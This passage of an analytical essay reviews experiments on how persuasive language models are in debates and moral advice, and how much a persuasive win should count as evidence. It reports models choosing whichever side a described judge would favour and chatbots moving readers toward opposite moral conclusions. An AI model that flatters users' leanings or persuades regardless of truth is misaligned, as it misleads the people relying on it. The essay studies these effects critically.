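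Even the first argument leaves out bus passengers who would face longer journeys, although the effect on them matters to whether Millbrook should adopt the limit. Personalization can therefore make an argument more relevant to a listener without making it a better case for the policy.

Salvi and colleagues used software that counts words in various categories to compare the debaters' texts. GPT-4 used more language associated with logical and analytical thinking than humans, who used more personal pronouns and wrote text that was easier to read. A further analysis found that humans told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust. But these measures barely differed between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The software also doesn't measure whether an argument is cogent, since a text full of "because" and "therefore" can still be badly reasoned.

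The researchers found no difference in style, so they suggest that GPT-4 used the data to choose different issues to raise, and they illustrate this with an example debate. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. If it is right, at least some listeners responded to reasons that mattered to them. Testing it would require coding the issues in each debate and then showing the tailored arguments to people with different profiles. If the arguments were better in general, rather than only suited to the original listener, they would persuade those people too.

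### Arguments tailored to the wrong person

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some readers received a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, others received one tailored to incorrect details, and others received the best message GPT-4 could write without tailoring. The figures below are persuasive effects in points.

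| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to incorrect details | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, tailored messages did no better than untailored ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Fit can matter, since on NATO, messages with the right details were much more persuasive than messages with the wrong ones. But the wrong details made messages less persuasive than untailored ones, while the right details gave them no advantage. Using more details about each reader didn't reliably help either.

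*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one. A message obviously meant for someone else may seem less relevant than one meant for everybody.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The most persuasive reasons may be ones that appeal to nearly everyone, in which case tailoring would replace a strong general argument with a weaker one that only seemed more relevant. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may be right about a group's average opinion but wrongly apply it to every member.

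The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the messages weren't personalized enough, and that basic demographic details are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their experiment doesn't rule out effective personalization by AI. They also point out that campaigns can actually get demographic details, and that these strongly influence political attitudes. Some studies have found gains from tailoring messages to psychological traits. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' personalities, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive.

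Argyle and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from customizing messages about immigration and schools, also compared the messages' arguments. They had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each message in one sentence. The full texts of the customized and generic messages differed noticeably, but the summaries largely overlapped, so customization had changed GPT-4's presentation much more than its arguments. If GPT-4 did choose different issues for different people in the Salvi debates, that could explain why the two experiments had different results. But a one-sentence summary can miss a good deal, and the experiments also differed in their topics and format.

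In the much larger British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), which is the best estimate of what it usually adds. The estimate from the Salvi debates is far less precise, and the true effect there may well be smaller than the 64.4 percent suggests. Reviews of past research can't settle the matter yet, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalization.

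The two results could also both be right. GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time in the Salvi debates, so choosing the reason that mattered most to a listener would have helped. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation is likely to include that reason even without personalization. If so, personalization helps most when a persuader can say only a little, but tailoring 200-word messages produced no gain, which is some evidence against this explanation.

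### Debating under formal rules

None of these experiments scored the arguments for quality. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to compare persuasive debaters directly with logically successful ones. They built a debating platform on rules that Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, published in 2006. The software classifies every sentence as one of six moves and records each debater's commitments, the statements that the debater has publicly accepted.

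| Move | What the speaker does | How the opponent can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts something | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede it, or question it |
| Why | Challenges a claim and asks for a reason | Give a reason, make a supporting claim, or retract the claim |
| Since | Supports a claim with reasons | Challenge, concede or question any of the reasons |
| Question | Asks for the other side's view | Claim it, claim the opposite, or retract it |
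| Concede | Accepts the other side's statement | No set reply |
| Retract | Withdraws the speaker's own statement | No set reply |

A debater wins when the opponent accepts the debater's opening claim or withdraws their own. In a debate about the speed limit, the proposer might claim that Millbrook should adopt it and, when challenged, cite Harwick's fall in injuries. The opponent could then ask why one town's results should apply to another. If the proposer had no answer and withdrew the claim, the opponent would win, but nothing forces the proposer to withdraw it. If neither side gives way within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is involved, the debate is a draw.

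The researchers recorded 192 debates about how far government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Thirteen computer science students at the University of Liverpool argued for left-wing and right-wing positions against each other or a model, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, none of which is recent, and each appeared in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model wrote each reply in one step. In the second, a team of agents (copies of the model with different tasks) proposed sentences for each move and chose the most persuasive. The third added retrieval, which let the team draw on a database of earlier political statements.

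For a separate measure of persuasiveness, crowdworkers compared excerpts from different debates and chose the speaker who made the more persuasive arguments. Seven people judged each pair of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgments.

### Turning wins into a ranking

The debate results and the crowd's choices both record one debater beating another. Robinson and colleagues turned each set into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ocampo and colleagues also used to rank arguments. The model gives each debater a strength, and a debater's chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of the two debaters' strengths. Robinson and colleagues counted a draw as half a win for each side.

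The model can rank debaters who never met. If Ana beats Ben in two debates out of three, and Ben beats Carl in two out of three, her odds against Carl are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, so the model predicts she would beat him four times out of five. This assumes that each debater has the same strength against every opponent, which could be false if Carl were unusually good at answering the kind of argument Ana relies on. The assumption matters here because many pairs never debated each other. The crowd's data had no such gaps, since the researchers collected 42 judgments for each pair of debaters.

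### The crowd's favourites and the formal winners

The crowd ranked all nine model set-ups above all 13 students. In the formal ranking, however, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its table shows five.) Each cell below gives the crowd's rank, then the formal rank, out of 22.

| Model | One step | Team of agents | Team with retrieval |
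|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd, 4th | 5th, 11th | 1st, 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th, 12th | 4th, 3rd | 2nd, 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th, 2nd | 7th, 8th | 6th, 5th |

GPT-4o and Grok 3 with retrieval were the crowd's two favourites but had the lowest formal ranks. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the additions made the models more appealing without reliably improving their reasoning. The team set-ups chose sentences partly for tone and emotional impact, so a gap between popularity and formal rank isn't surprising. But Mistral working as a team did better in both rankings with retrieval than without it, and GPT-4o working in one step ranked highly in both.

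The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's distance, the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. The distance was 0.381, or 88 of the 231 possible pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so these two agree somewhat more than expected by chance.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Pairs on which the rankings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a student | 117 | 27 |
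| Two students | 78 | 39 |
| Two model set-ups | 36 | 22 |

The crowd's ranking and the ranking under the formal rules match mainly in placing models above students. They order exactly half of the student pairs differently, so the crowd's preference between two students doesn't indicate which one did better under the formal rules. Among the models, they order more than half of the pairs differently.

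This makes one of the paper's conclusions look too strong. Robinson and colleagues say the models fell sharply in the formal ranking while humans showed the opposite pattern. Yet the models' average formal rank was 8th and the students' was 14th, and students filled all eight of the lowest places. The best students matched or beat the models, but most students did not.

The lack of agreement among students may also be partly noise. The human debates allowed at most 60 student appearances, fewer than five per student on average (the paper says about six). One lucky win or premature concession could move a student several places. The researchers call the paper exploratory, and it has no significance tests, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

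### When stubbornness counts as logic

A bigger problem is that the formal ranking doesn't measure whether a debater's reasons support their claims. The rules limit what kind of reply a debater can make, but the proposer could answer a challenge about Harwick with the poll of parents, and the software would still record a reason. A debater who never gives up the opening claim also can't lose under these rules, because the worst possible result is a draw.

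The debates also had no neutral judge, so each model decided whether its own message contained a concession or retraction that should end the debate. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people also have to recognise for themselves when they have lost, but they acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others. The models' instructions also ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. A model that was unwilling to concede could therefore rise in the ranking while arguing poorly.

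Argumentation theorists value arguments that help resolve a disagreement, and someone who admits that an opponent has a good point may be reasoning better than someone who doesn't. The formal ranking can count that admission as a defeat. Some of the students in the lowest eight places may have argued badly, while others may just have been more willing to change their position.

GPT-4o classified each of the human debaters' sentences by the move it made. In a test on 60 sentences, it scored about 0.6 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. It mostly confused challenges with neutral questions, which matters less than missing a concession would. When the researchers left out challenges and neutral questions, its score was still about 0.75.

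Another difference is that crowdworkers read excerpts of four consecutive turns, whereas the formal result depended on the whole debate. An argument that looked strong in an excerpt might have failed ten turns later. The two rankings would therefore probably differ somewhat even if both measured the same quality perfectly.

All the debates were about one broad topic, and some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The experiment shows that the debaters a crowd finds persuasive don't always win under a particular set of rules. Because those rules don't test whether reasons support conclusions, the experiment can't show that the crowd preferred worse reasoning. A better test would have independent judges score each argument in the same transcripts for cogency, without knowing who had won.

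### Scoring the arguments and choosing a winner

In a smaller study, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), de Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model, on topics ranging from legalising cannabis to whether cats are better than dogs. In 41 of them, GPT-4 Turbo followed a formal model of educational debate and planned its strategy before replying. Five professional annotators read the transcripts and assessed whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and supported the point, and how strong the argument was. They then chose the winner of each debate.

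The specialist annotators agreed closely about the arguments, with an average kappa of 0.86, but much less about who had won, with a kappa of 0.41. About 27 percent of the time, they chose a winner other than the side whose arguments they had given the higher total score. Those choices aren't necessarily mistakes, since adding up scores favours a debater who makes many decent points over one who makes a single decisive one.

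De Wynter and Yuan then asked four other models to do the annotators' job. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from moderate to none, depending on the model and the question. The models often labeled an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators had found some. On average, they chose the side they had given more points as the winner only 55 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people. GPT-4o almost never called a debate a draw, while the annotators called about a quarter of the debates draws.

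De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. Their results are suggestive, but all of the models are now old, and the ones that failed the questions were not the ones that had debated. The researchers sensibly chose different models to avoid favouritism in the scoring, so they never tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could analyse its own debates. Disagreeing with annotators is also not quite the same as failing to understand. Two of the models often ignored the required answer format, and the two designed for step-by-step reasoning were the least consistent. These problems may reflect how the models handled the task more than what they could work out.

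In one part of the study, the researchers turned the transcripts into audio and played them to three groups of five people. In the group that didn't know AI was involved, 62 percent reported changing their position, compared with about 34 percent in each of the groups that did know. All the groups heard the same arguments, so argument quality can't explain the difference. But the groups were very small, and in the Salvi debates, participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who didn't. That was only a correlation, and some of them may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

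### Winning with the lower-rated argument

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and argument quality in debates between models. The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They treated a model's answer as its prior belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question, and they kept the 145 questions that each of the four models answered consistently. The models then debated these questions, defending either their usual answer or the opposite. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

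Models won debates more often when they defended their usual answer. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it rated the ones against the usual answer as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that a model may write more elaborate arguments when it defends a position it would normally reject. The model's usual answer could still win because the judge already agrees with it. Models from different developers often give similar answers to moral questions, and nobody had tested the judge's opinions in the way the debaters' were tested. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns.

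No person judged the debates or the arguments. GPT-5's ratings are closer to a measure of how strong the arguments seem than to an independent measure of their cogency. People might pick different winners and rate the arguments differently. But people begin with opinions, and a debater who defends what the audience already believes can win with a weaker case.

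## Persuasion on moral questions, where there is no answer key

Nobody can look up the answer to a moral question, and asking ethicists doesn't settle it, because they disagree about cases, principles and entire ethical frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed about a case.

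Researchers therefore can't measure a truth advantage on moral questions the way they did with conspiracy theories, but they can still check a good deal about the arguments.

### What can still be checked

Suppose someone agrees to sell an old laptop to her uncle for $200, then finds she could get $300 for it online. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for keeping the agreement and four for selling online. The table compares the two pieces of advice on four tests.

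| Test | Advice to sell online | Advice to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the reasons? | Only if $100 outweighs a promise, which the advice never argues | Only if trust outweighs $100, which the advice does claim |
| Are the factual premises accurate? | It predicts that the uncle will understand, which may be false | It predicts that his gratitude will bring more joy than the money, which may be false |
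| Does it answer the obvious objection? | No, it never mentions the promise | Partly, since it says the money matters less |
| Would it give the same verdict in similar cases? | It would have to let the uncle back out if he found a cheaper laptop | It would have to hold even if the online offer were $3,000 |

The advice to keep the promise does somewhat better here. But a better writer could fix the other argument by saying that a casual family agreement isn't a solemn promise, that the uncle can easily find another laptop, and that the seller needs the $100 for rent. Both arguments might then pass every test, and the seller would still have to decide how much her word to her uncle matters. An argument can also fail a test and still have the right conclusion, because people can defend a right answer badly.

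Language models often fail the consistency test. Carro and colleagues had to drop 155 of their original 300 questions because at least one of their four models changed its answer after a rewording. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models favoured inaction over action and answered "no" more often than "yes". Someone who asks such a model "Should I tell her?" and someone who asks "Should I keep it from her?" could get opposite advice because both are told "no". Advice can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's answers to two famous dilemmas shifted from one version to the next towards utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences.

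### Conflicting advice about the trolley problem

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment that used ChatGPT's inconsistency to test how easily people follow moral advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind.

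They then recruited 1,851 US residents and gave each of them one answer and one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Half the participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT and half that it came from a moral advisor.

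Participants' judgments followed the advice in both versions. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) gives the earlier experiment's percentages for the bridge. Among people who thought they were reading ChatGPT's answer, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger if the answer argued for the sacrifice, and 25 percent if it argued against. When the answer was attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent.

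These percentages cover only the 767 participants who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice were presumably more likely to fail that check, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice, so it can't show which of the two answers moved people more.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much ChatGPT influences them, but the 80 percent alone doesn't show this. In the bridge version with ChatGPT, the gap between the two groups was 38 points. If advice only moves people towards itself, an average of about 19 percent of readers changed their judgment, which is close to the 20 percent who said they would have judged differently.

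Better evidence comes from looking at which participants said they would have judged differently without the advice. The researchers used participants' own accounts to work out what everyone would have judged without it, and in three of four comparisons the gap between the groups was no smaller than in their actual judgments. The people who said they would have judged differently must therefore have included roughly as many who had rejected the advice as had followed it. Participants seem to have had little idea whether the advice had changed their own minds. They also thought other people were easier to influence, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

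The experiment no longer reflects how ChatGPT behaves. By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

### Moving people to opposite conclusions

Someone who leaves this experiment convinced that pushing the stranger is right can infer which answer the chatbot gave her, but not that the answer is correct. If the same chatbot had given the opposite answer, it would have convinced many readers like her of the opposite.

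Both answers may still have given the reader real reasons. Five deaths are worse than one, and using a stranger's body to stop a trolley is a serious wrong. A reader who had thought of only one of these reasons has learned something from an answer that raised the other. But she hasn't learned how to weigh them, and the answer argued for only one side.

The opposite-conclusions test doesn't require the two effects to be exactly equal. A model may persuade more people of one answer because the audience already leaned that way or had more room to move in that direction.

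Landes and colleagues ran the test on everyday dilemmas like the one about the laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their paper, in introducing contests between AI and expert persuaders, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with advice for either the selfish or the unselfish option. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD, though GPT-4o had written all of it. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read unselfish advice. The stated author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy overall.

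The second study measured judgments before and after the advice. Its 490 participants first asked a chatbot about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. All participants then read prepared advice on the original dilemma, believing that the same chatbot had written it.

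| Earlier behaviour of the chatbot | Shift after selfish advice | Shift after unselfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 points towards the selfish option | 6 points towards the unselfish option |
| Useless | 18 points towards the selfish option | 11 points towards the unselfish option |

These shifts are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression table. The chatbot's earlier behaviour made no significant difference, so participants weren't deferring to an adviser with a good record. The selfish advice probably moved people further because most of them started on the unselfish side.

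Typical effects are likely to be smaller. The researchers used only the laptop dilemma and one about a used car, and they chose both because the advice had worked on them in the first study. They also measured judgments immediately, and changing one's mind about a laptop is a modest change in moral stance.

The basic result seems to hold more widely. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties rather than consequences).

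### Advice without an argument

If people follow moral advice because of its reasons, removing the reasons should weaken its influence. Krügel and colleagues tested this in their 2026 follow-up, *Justification optional*. They took two of ChatGPT's old answers about sacrificing one person to save five and deleted everything except the recommendation. The table gives the share of 1,269 participants who approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge.

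| Stated adviser | Advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | For the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Against the sacrifice | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | For the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Against the sacrifice | 18% | 19% |

ChatGPT's arguments made no detectable difference to people's judgments, though they did make its advice seem more plausible. Among people who followed the advice, those who had read the argument rated its plausibility 4.3 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are uncomfortable and that any advice offers an easy way out.

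In their third study, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people one of three versions of the selfish advice. The first gave the original reasons. The second gave the recommendation and restated the dilemma in neutral terms, to keep the length similar. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved people about seven points towards the selfish option, and the original reasons did not do significantly better. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about seven points towards the unselfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it "seems good enough", which they find worrying. A person who accepts a physicist's word about states of matter is relying on expertise, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing that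 eating meat is immoral only because a friend says so. Someone who believes it for that reason hasn't understood why it would be wrong, and may not be able to apply the lesson to other cases. Moral questions also have no answer key, so nobody can check how often a moral adviser has been right.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first seems. The paper reports an average shift of 8.4 points across the group given the original reasons and the group given only the recommendation. If the two groups were about the same size, the original reasons must have moved people by about ten points, three more than the recommendation alone. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of roughly nine points in the final ratings, so it could easily have missed a real difference of three.

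Even the bare versions contained the most important reason. Restating the laptop dilemma reminds the reader that she could get $300 instead of $200, and anyone who reads about the bridge knows that five lives are at stake. Participants may have been weighing reasons they already had, with the recommendation settling their choice. If so, these experiments show that a model's extra sentences add little in familiar dilemmas, not that people ignore reasons. The reaction to the sentient laptops suggests that participants were at least reading the reasons they were given.

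### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

People often think highly of the moral advice that models give. Landes and colleagues report that *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that readers rated a model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a professional ethicist's. The ethicist was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for the New York Times. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that readers found the model's answers more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced.

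This is evidence only about perceived quality. Readers who call advice "correct" mean that they agree with it, because there is no independent standard to check it against. Style may also have helped. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that in earlier comparisons of human and machine moral judgments, sophisticated language may have made the models seem more intelligent. A newspaper columnist, unlike a chatbot, also has to entertain readers, which could lower his ratings for thoughtfulness.

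High ratings for quality don't predict persuasion very well either. In the first laptop study, participants rated the unselfish advice 79 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice 39. In the second study, the selfish advice about the laptop and the used car shifted people's views more than the unselfish advice did.

### Models arguing against their own answers

Persuasiveness also did not match rated quality in the debates run by Carro and colleagues. Models won more often when they defended their usual answers, but their arguments got higher ratings when they argued against those answers. All the judges were language models, so the results may not apply to people.

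The researchers also had one model argue its case without an opponent to the judge, which could ask questions. The model was again more persuasive when it defended its usual answer. A weak opponent therefore can't fully explain this result, but a sympathetic judge still could.

Carro and colleagues see the wins as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which underlies proposals to supervise AI through debate. They reason that a model lies when it argues against what it believes, even on a question without a correct answer. But a model's usual answer may be mistaken, and then this advantage would help the wrong side. It would also be odd for the supposed lies to be rated higher, unless lying takes more effort and the extra effort raises the ratings.

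Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. The researchers described the judge as someone likely to reject a model's usual answer, for example a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that this judge would prefer. If they behave similarly with users, people who reveal opposite moral leanings may get equally good arguments for what they already think.

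### Moral words and harder sentences

Models also write about moral matters differently from people. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) reanalysed arguments from Anthropic's persuasion experiment, comparing those written by Claude 3 Opus with those written by people. The two sets had been about equally persuasive.

| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | People |
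|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling needed to read the text easily | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Moral words per argument | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Emotional tone (0 is neutral, higher is more positive) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Claude used "suffering", "dignity" and "protect" far more often than people did, while people more often wrote "love" and "country". Research on persuasion usually finds that text is more persuasive when it is easier to read. Carrasco-Farré suggests that the moral language may have made up for Claude's harder sentences, or that readers may have taken the difficulty as a sign of substance. He stresses that his comparison can't show what caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment gives some reason to doubt that the moral language helped, since models told to appeal to moral values were less persuasive than models given the basic instructions.

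The analysis also appears to count each argument three times. It is based on 1,251 reader responses, each argument had three readers, and every word count in the paper is divisible by three. If so, the averages are still right, but the margins of error are too narrow. The differences in the table would probably remain after a correction, but some smaller differences, such as those for particular kinds of moral words, might not.

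A count of moral words also doesn't show whether an argument is manipulative. The word "suffering" in an argument for lab-grown meat may be meant to stir the reader's feelings, or it may name the main reason for giving up slaughter. Emotional tone was the same for both kinds of author, but it was measured only as positive words minus negative ones, so an argument full of both would score as neutral.

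### Whether emotion belongs in a moral argument

Some emotional appeals are a legitimate part of moral argument. Aristotle thought that persuading people well included evoking the right emotion in them, and there is a good case for this in ethics. Suppose a Millbrook mother describes the day a car hit her son. Her story adds almost nothing to the town's injury statistics, and it doesn't prove that the council should lower the speed limit. But a driver who had thought of injuries only as a number may realise for the first time how bad one is, and conclude that it matters more than two minutes of his time. Logic alone can't establish that injuries matter more than delays, though he can use it to work out what follows if they do.

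On this view, listeners who respond to something other than formal validity may be reasoning well. A model that only listed valid inferences would serve only part of the purpose of a moral argument.

The reply is that feelings are a poor guide to how much one consideration matters relative to another. Krügel and colleagues (2023) point out that moral intuitions are vulnerable to emotion and bias, and that morally irrelevant changes in how a case is described can reverse people's judgments. Another Millbrook resident might describe how slow traffic made him miss the last hour of his father's life. His story could move people just as much, but readers can't tell from either story how often such things happen. A model can write a story like this for either side in seconds and invent the people in it.

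Both arguments have some force, and the tests from the laptop case help to separate good emotional appeals from bad ones. An appeal is legitimate if it draws attention to something true and relevant that the listener had underrated, and if she would give it the same weight after hearing an equally vivid story from the other side. The emotional rewordings that helped fallacies go unnoticed would fail these tests, because they added feeling but no reason.

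Emotion can also make people harder to persuade. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but that both tended to have less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. Someone disgusted by the thought of pushing a stranger off a bridge may be recognising a wrong that the arguments leave out or refusing to listen to a good argument, so her resistance is no better a guide to the right answer than another reader's agreement.

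## How much a win should raise confidence in the winning case

A reader's agreement is a poor guide to the right answer on a moral question. On questions of fact, though, good cases may win more often than bad ones, and then someone who hears only that a case won has learned something. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(win if the case is good) / P(win if the case is bad)

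Odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent confidence, and in general odds of *o* to 1 mean a confidence of *o* / (1 + *o*).

Suppose a Millbrook resident thinks the lower speed limit is equally likely to reduce injuries or not, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She then hears that a chatbot has convinced her neighbour that it would reduce them. If the chatbot wins 60 percent of the time when it argues for something true and 40 percent of the time when it argues for something false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and her confidence should rise to 60 percent. If it wins 95 percent of the time either way, the ratio is 1, and her confidence should stay at 50 percent. A high win rate alone is therefore no reason to believe the chatbot. She also needs to know how often it wins when it argues for something false.

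### The rule applied to reported results

An answer key shows whether a conclusion is true, but not whether the argument for it is cogent. So in the table below, calling a case "good" means only that its conclusion is true.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model won if someone who had chosen the other answer switched to the model's answer. The last row uses the first study of bunking and debunking by Costello and colleagues.

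| Result | With a true conclusion | With a false conclusion | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in the first quiz conversation | 82% | 60% | 1.37 | 58% |
| Win in the last quiz conversation | 81% | 78% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Shift of at least 40 points on a conspiracy theory | 16% | 7% | 2.29 | 70% |

The 58 percent applies to a persuader the listener has never dealt with before. Jones and colleagues found the difference behind that figure in an exploratory analysis that pooled four experiments, so it needs a separate test. The 51 percent applies to the last of five conversations, where the difference between 81 and 78 percent could easily be chance.

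A win seems to be stronger evidence when the person was confident at the start. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who rated their confidence at 90 out of 100 switched 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 60 percent when it was wrong. At a confidence of 50, the figures were 83 and 82 percent. A win over the more confident group would raise an outsider's confidence that the model was right from 50 to 56 percent, while a win over the less confident group would hardly change it. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they aren't sure of, so the second case is likely to be more common.

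The 70 percent figure is the least like a debate result, because nobody argued against the model or declared a winner. Part of the gap between 16 and 7 percent may also come from the limits of the scale, and the researchers noticed the difference only after looking at the data. The figure applies only if an outsider knows that the shift was at least 40 points. Most shifts were smaller, and a smaller shift has a ratio of 84/93, or 0.90, which would lower confidence in the model's side to 47 percent.

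A loss can be more informative than a win. In the first quiz conversations, the model failed to persuade 18 percent of people when it was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. An outsider who hears that it failed should lower her confidence in its answer from 50 percent to 31, a drop of 19 points. A win should raise her confidence by only 8 points, to 58 percent.

All these figures start from even odds. Someone who thought a claim 20 percent likely to be true should raise that estimate to about 25 percent after a win with a ratio of 1.37.

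Applying the ratio again for each person who accepts the same argument would also be a mistake. Ten wins at 1.37 each would give odds of about 23 to 1, or 96 percent confidence, but only if the listeners' mistakes were independent. People who all lack the same fact will probably miss the same flaw, and then the tenth win adds almost no evidence. The neighbour should not treat his own change of mind as further evidence either, because he has already taken account of the arguments that produced it.

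### Why skill makes a win less informative

The likelihood ratio also depends on how good the persuader is. A simple model shows why. Let *d* be the persuader's advantage in skill, and let *b* be the help that comes from having a good case. The log-odds of winning, which are the natural logarithm of P(win) / P(loss), are then:

*d* + *b* if the case is good

*d* − *b* if the case is bad

With *b* = 0.5, the model gives these results:

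| Skill advantage | Wins with a good case | Wins with a bad case | Ratio after a win | Ratio after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = −2 | 18% | 8% | 2.40 | 0.88 |
| *d* = 0 | 62% | 38% | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| *d* = 2 | 92% | 82% | 1.13 | 0.42 |

Starting from even odds, a win by an evenly matched persuader raises confidence to 62 percent. A win by the highly skilled persuader raises it only to 53 percent, because that persuader usually wins even with a bad case. If the skilled persuader loses, confidence should fall to 29 percent. The likelihood ratio for a win divided by the likelihood ratio for a loss is always e²ᵇ, about 2.7 here, so as skill increases, wins become less informative, while losses become more informative but rarer.

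This illustration uses invented values for *b* and *d*. The model assumes that every case is either good or bad, that only the persuader's skill and the quality of the case affect the result, and that a good case helps strong and weak persuaders equally.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with ordinary participants at arguing for assigned answers. The people won 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 won more often, at 78 and 63 percent, but the ratio was only 1.24. A win by a person would therefore raise confidence that the answer is true from 50 to 66 percent, and a win by GPT-5 would raise it to 55 percent.

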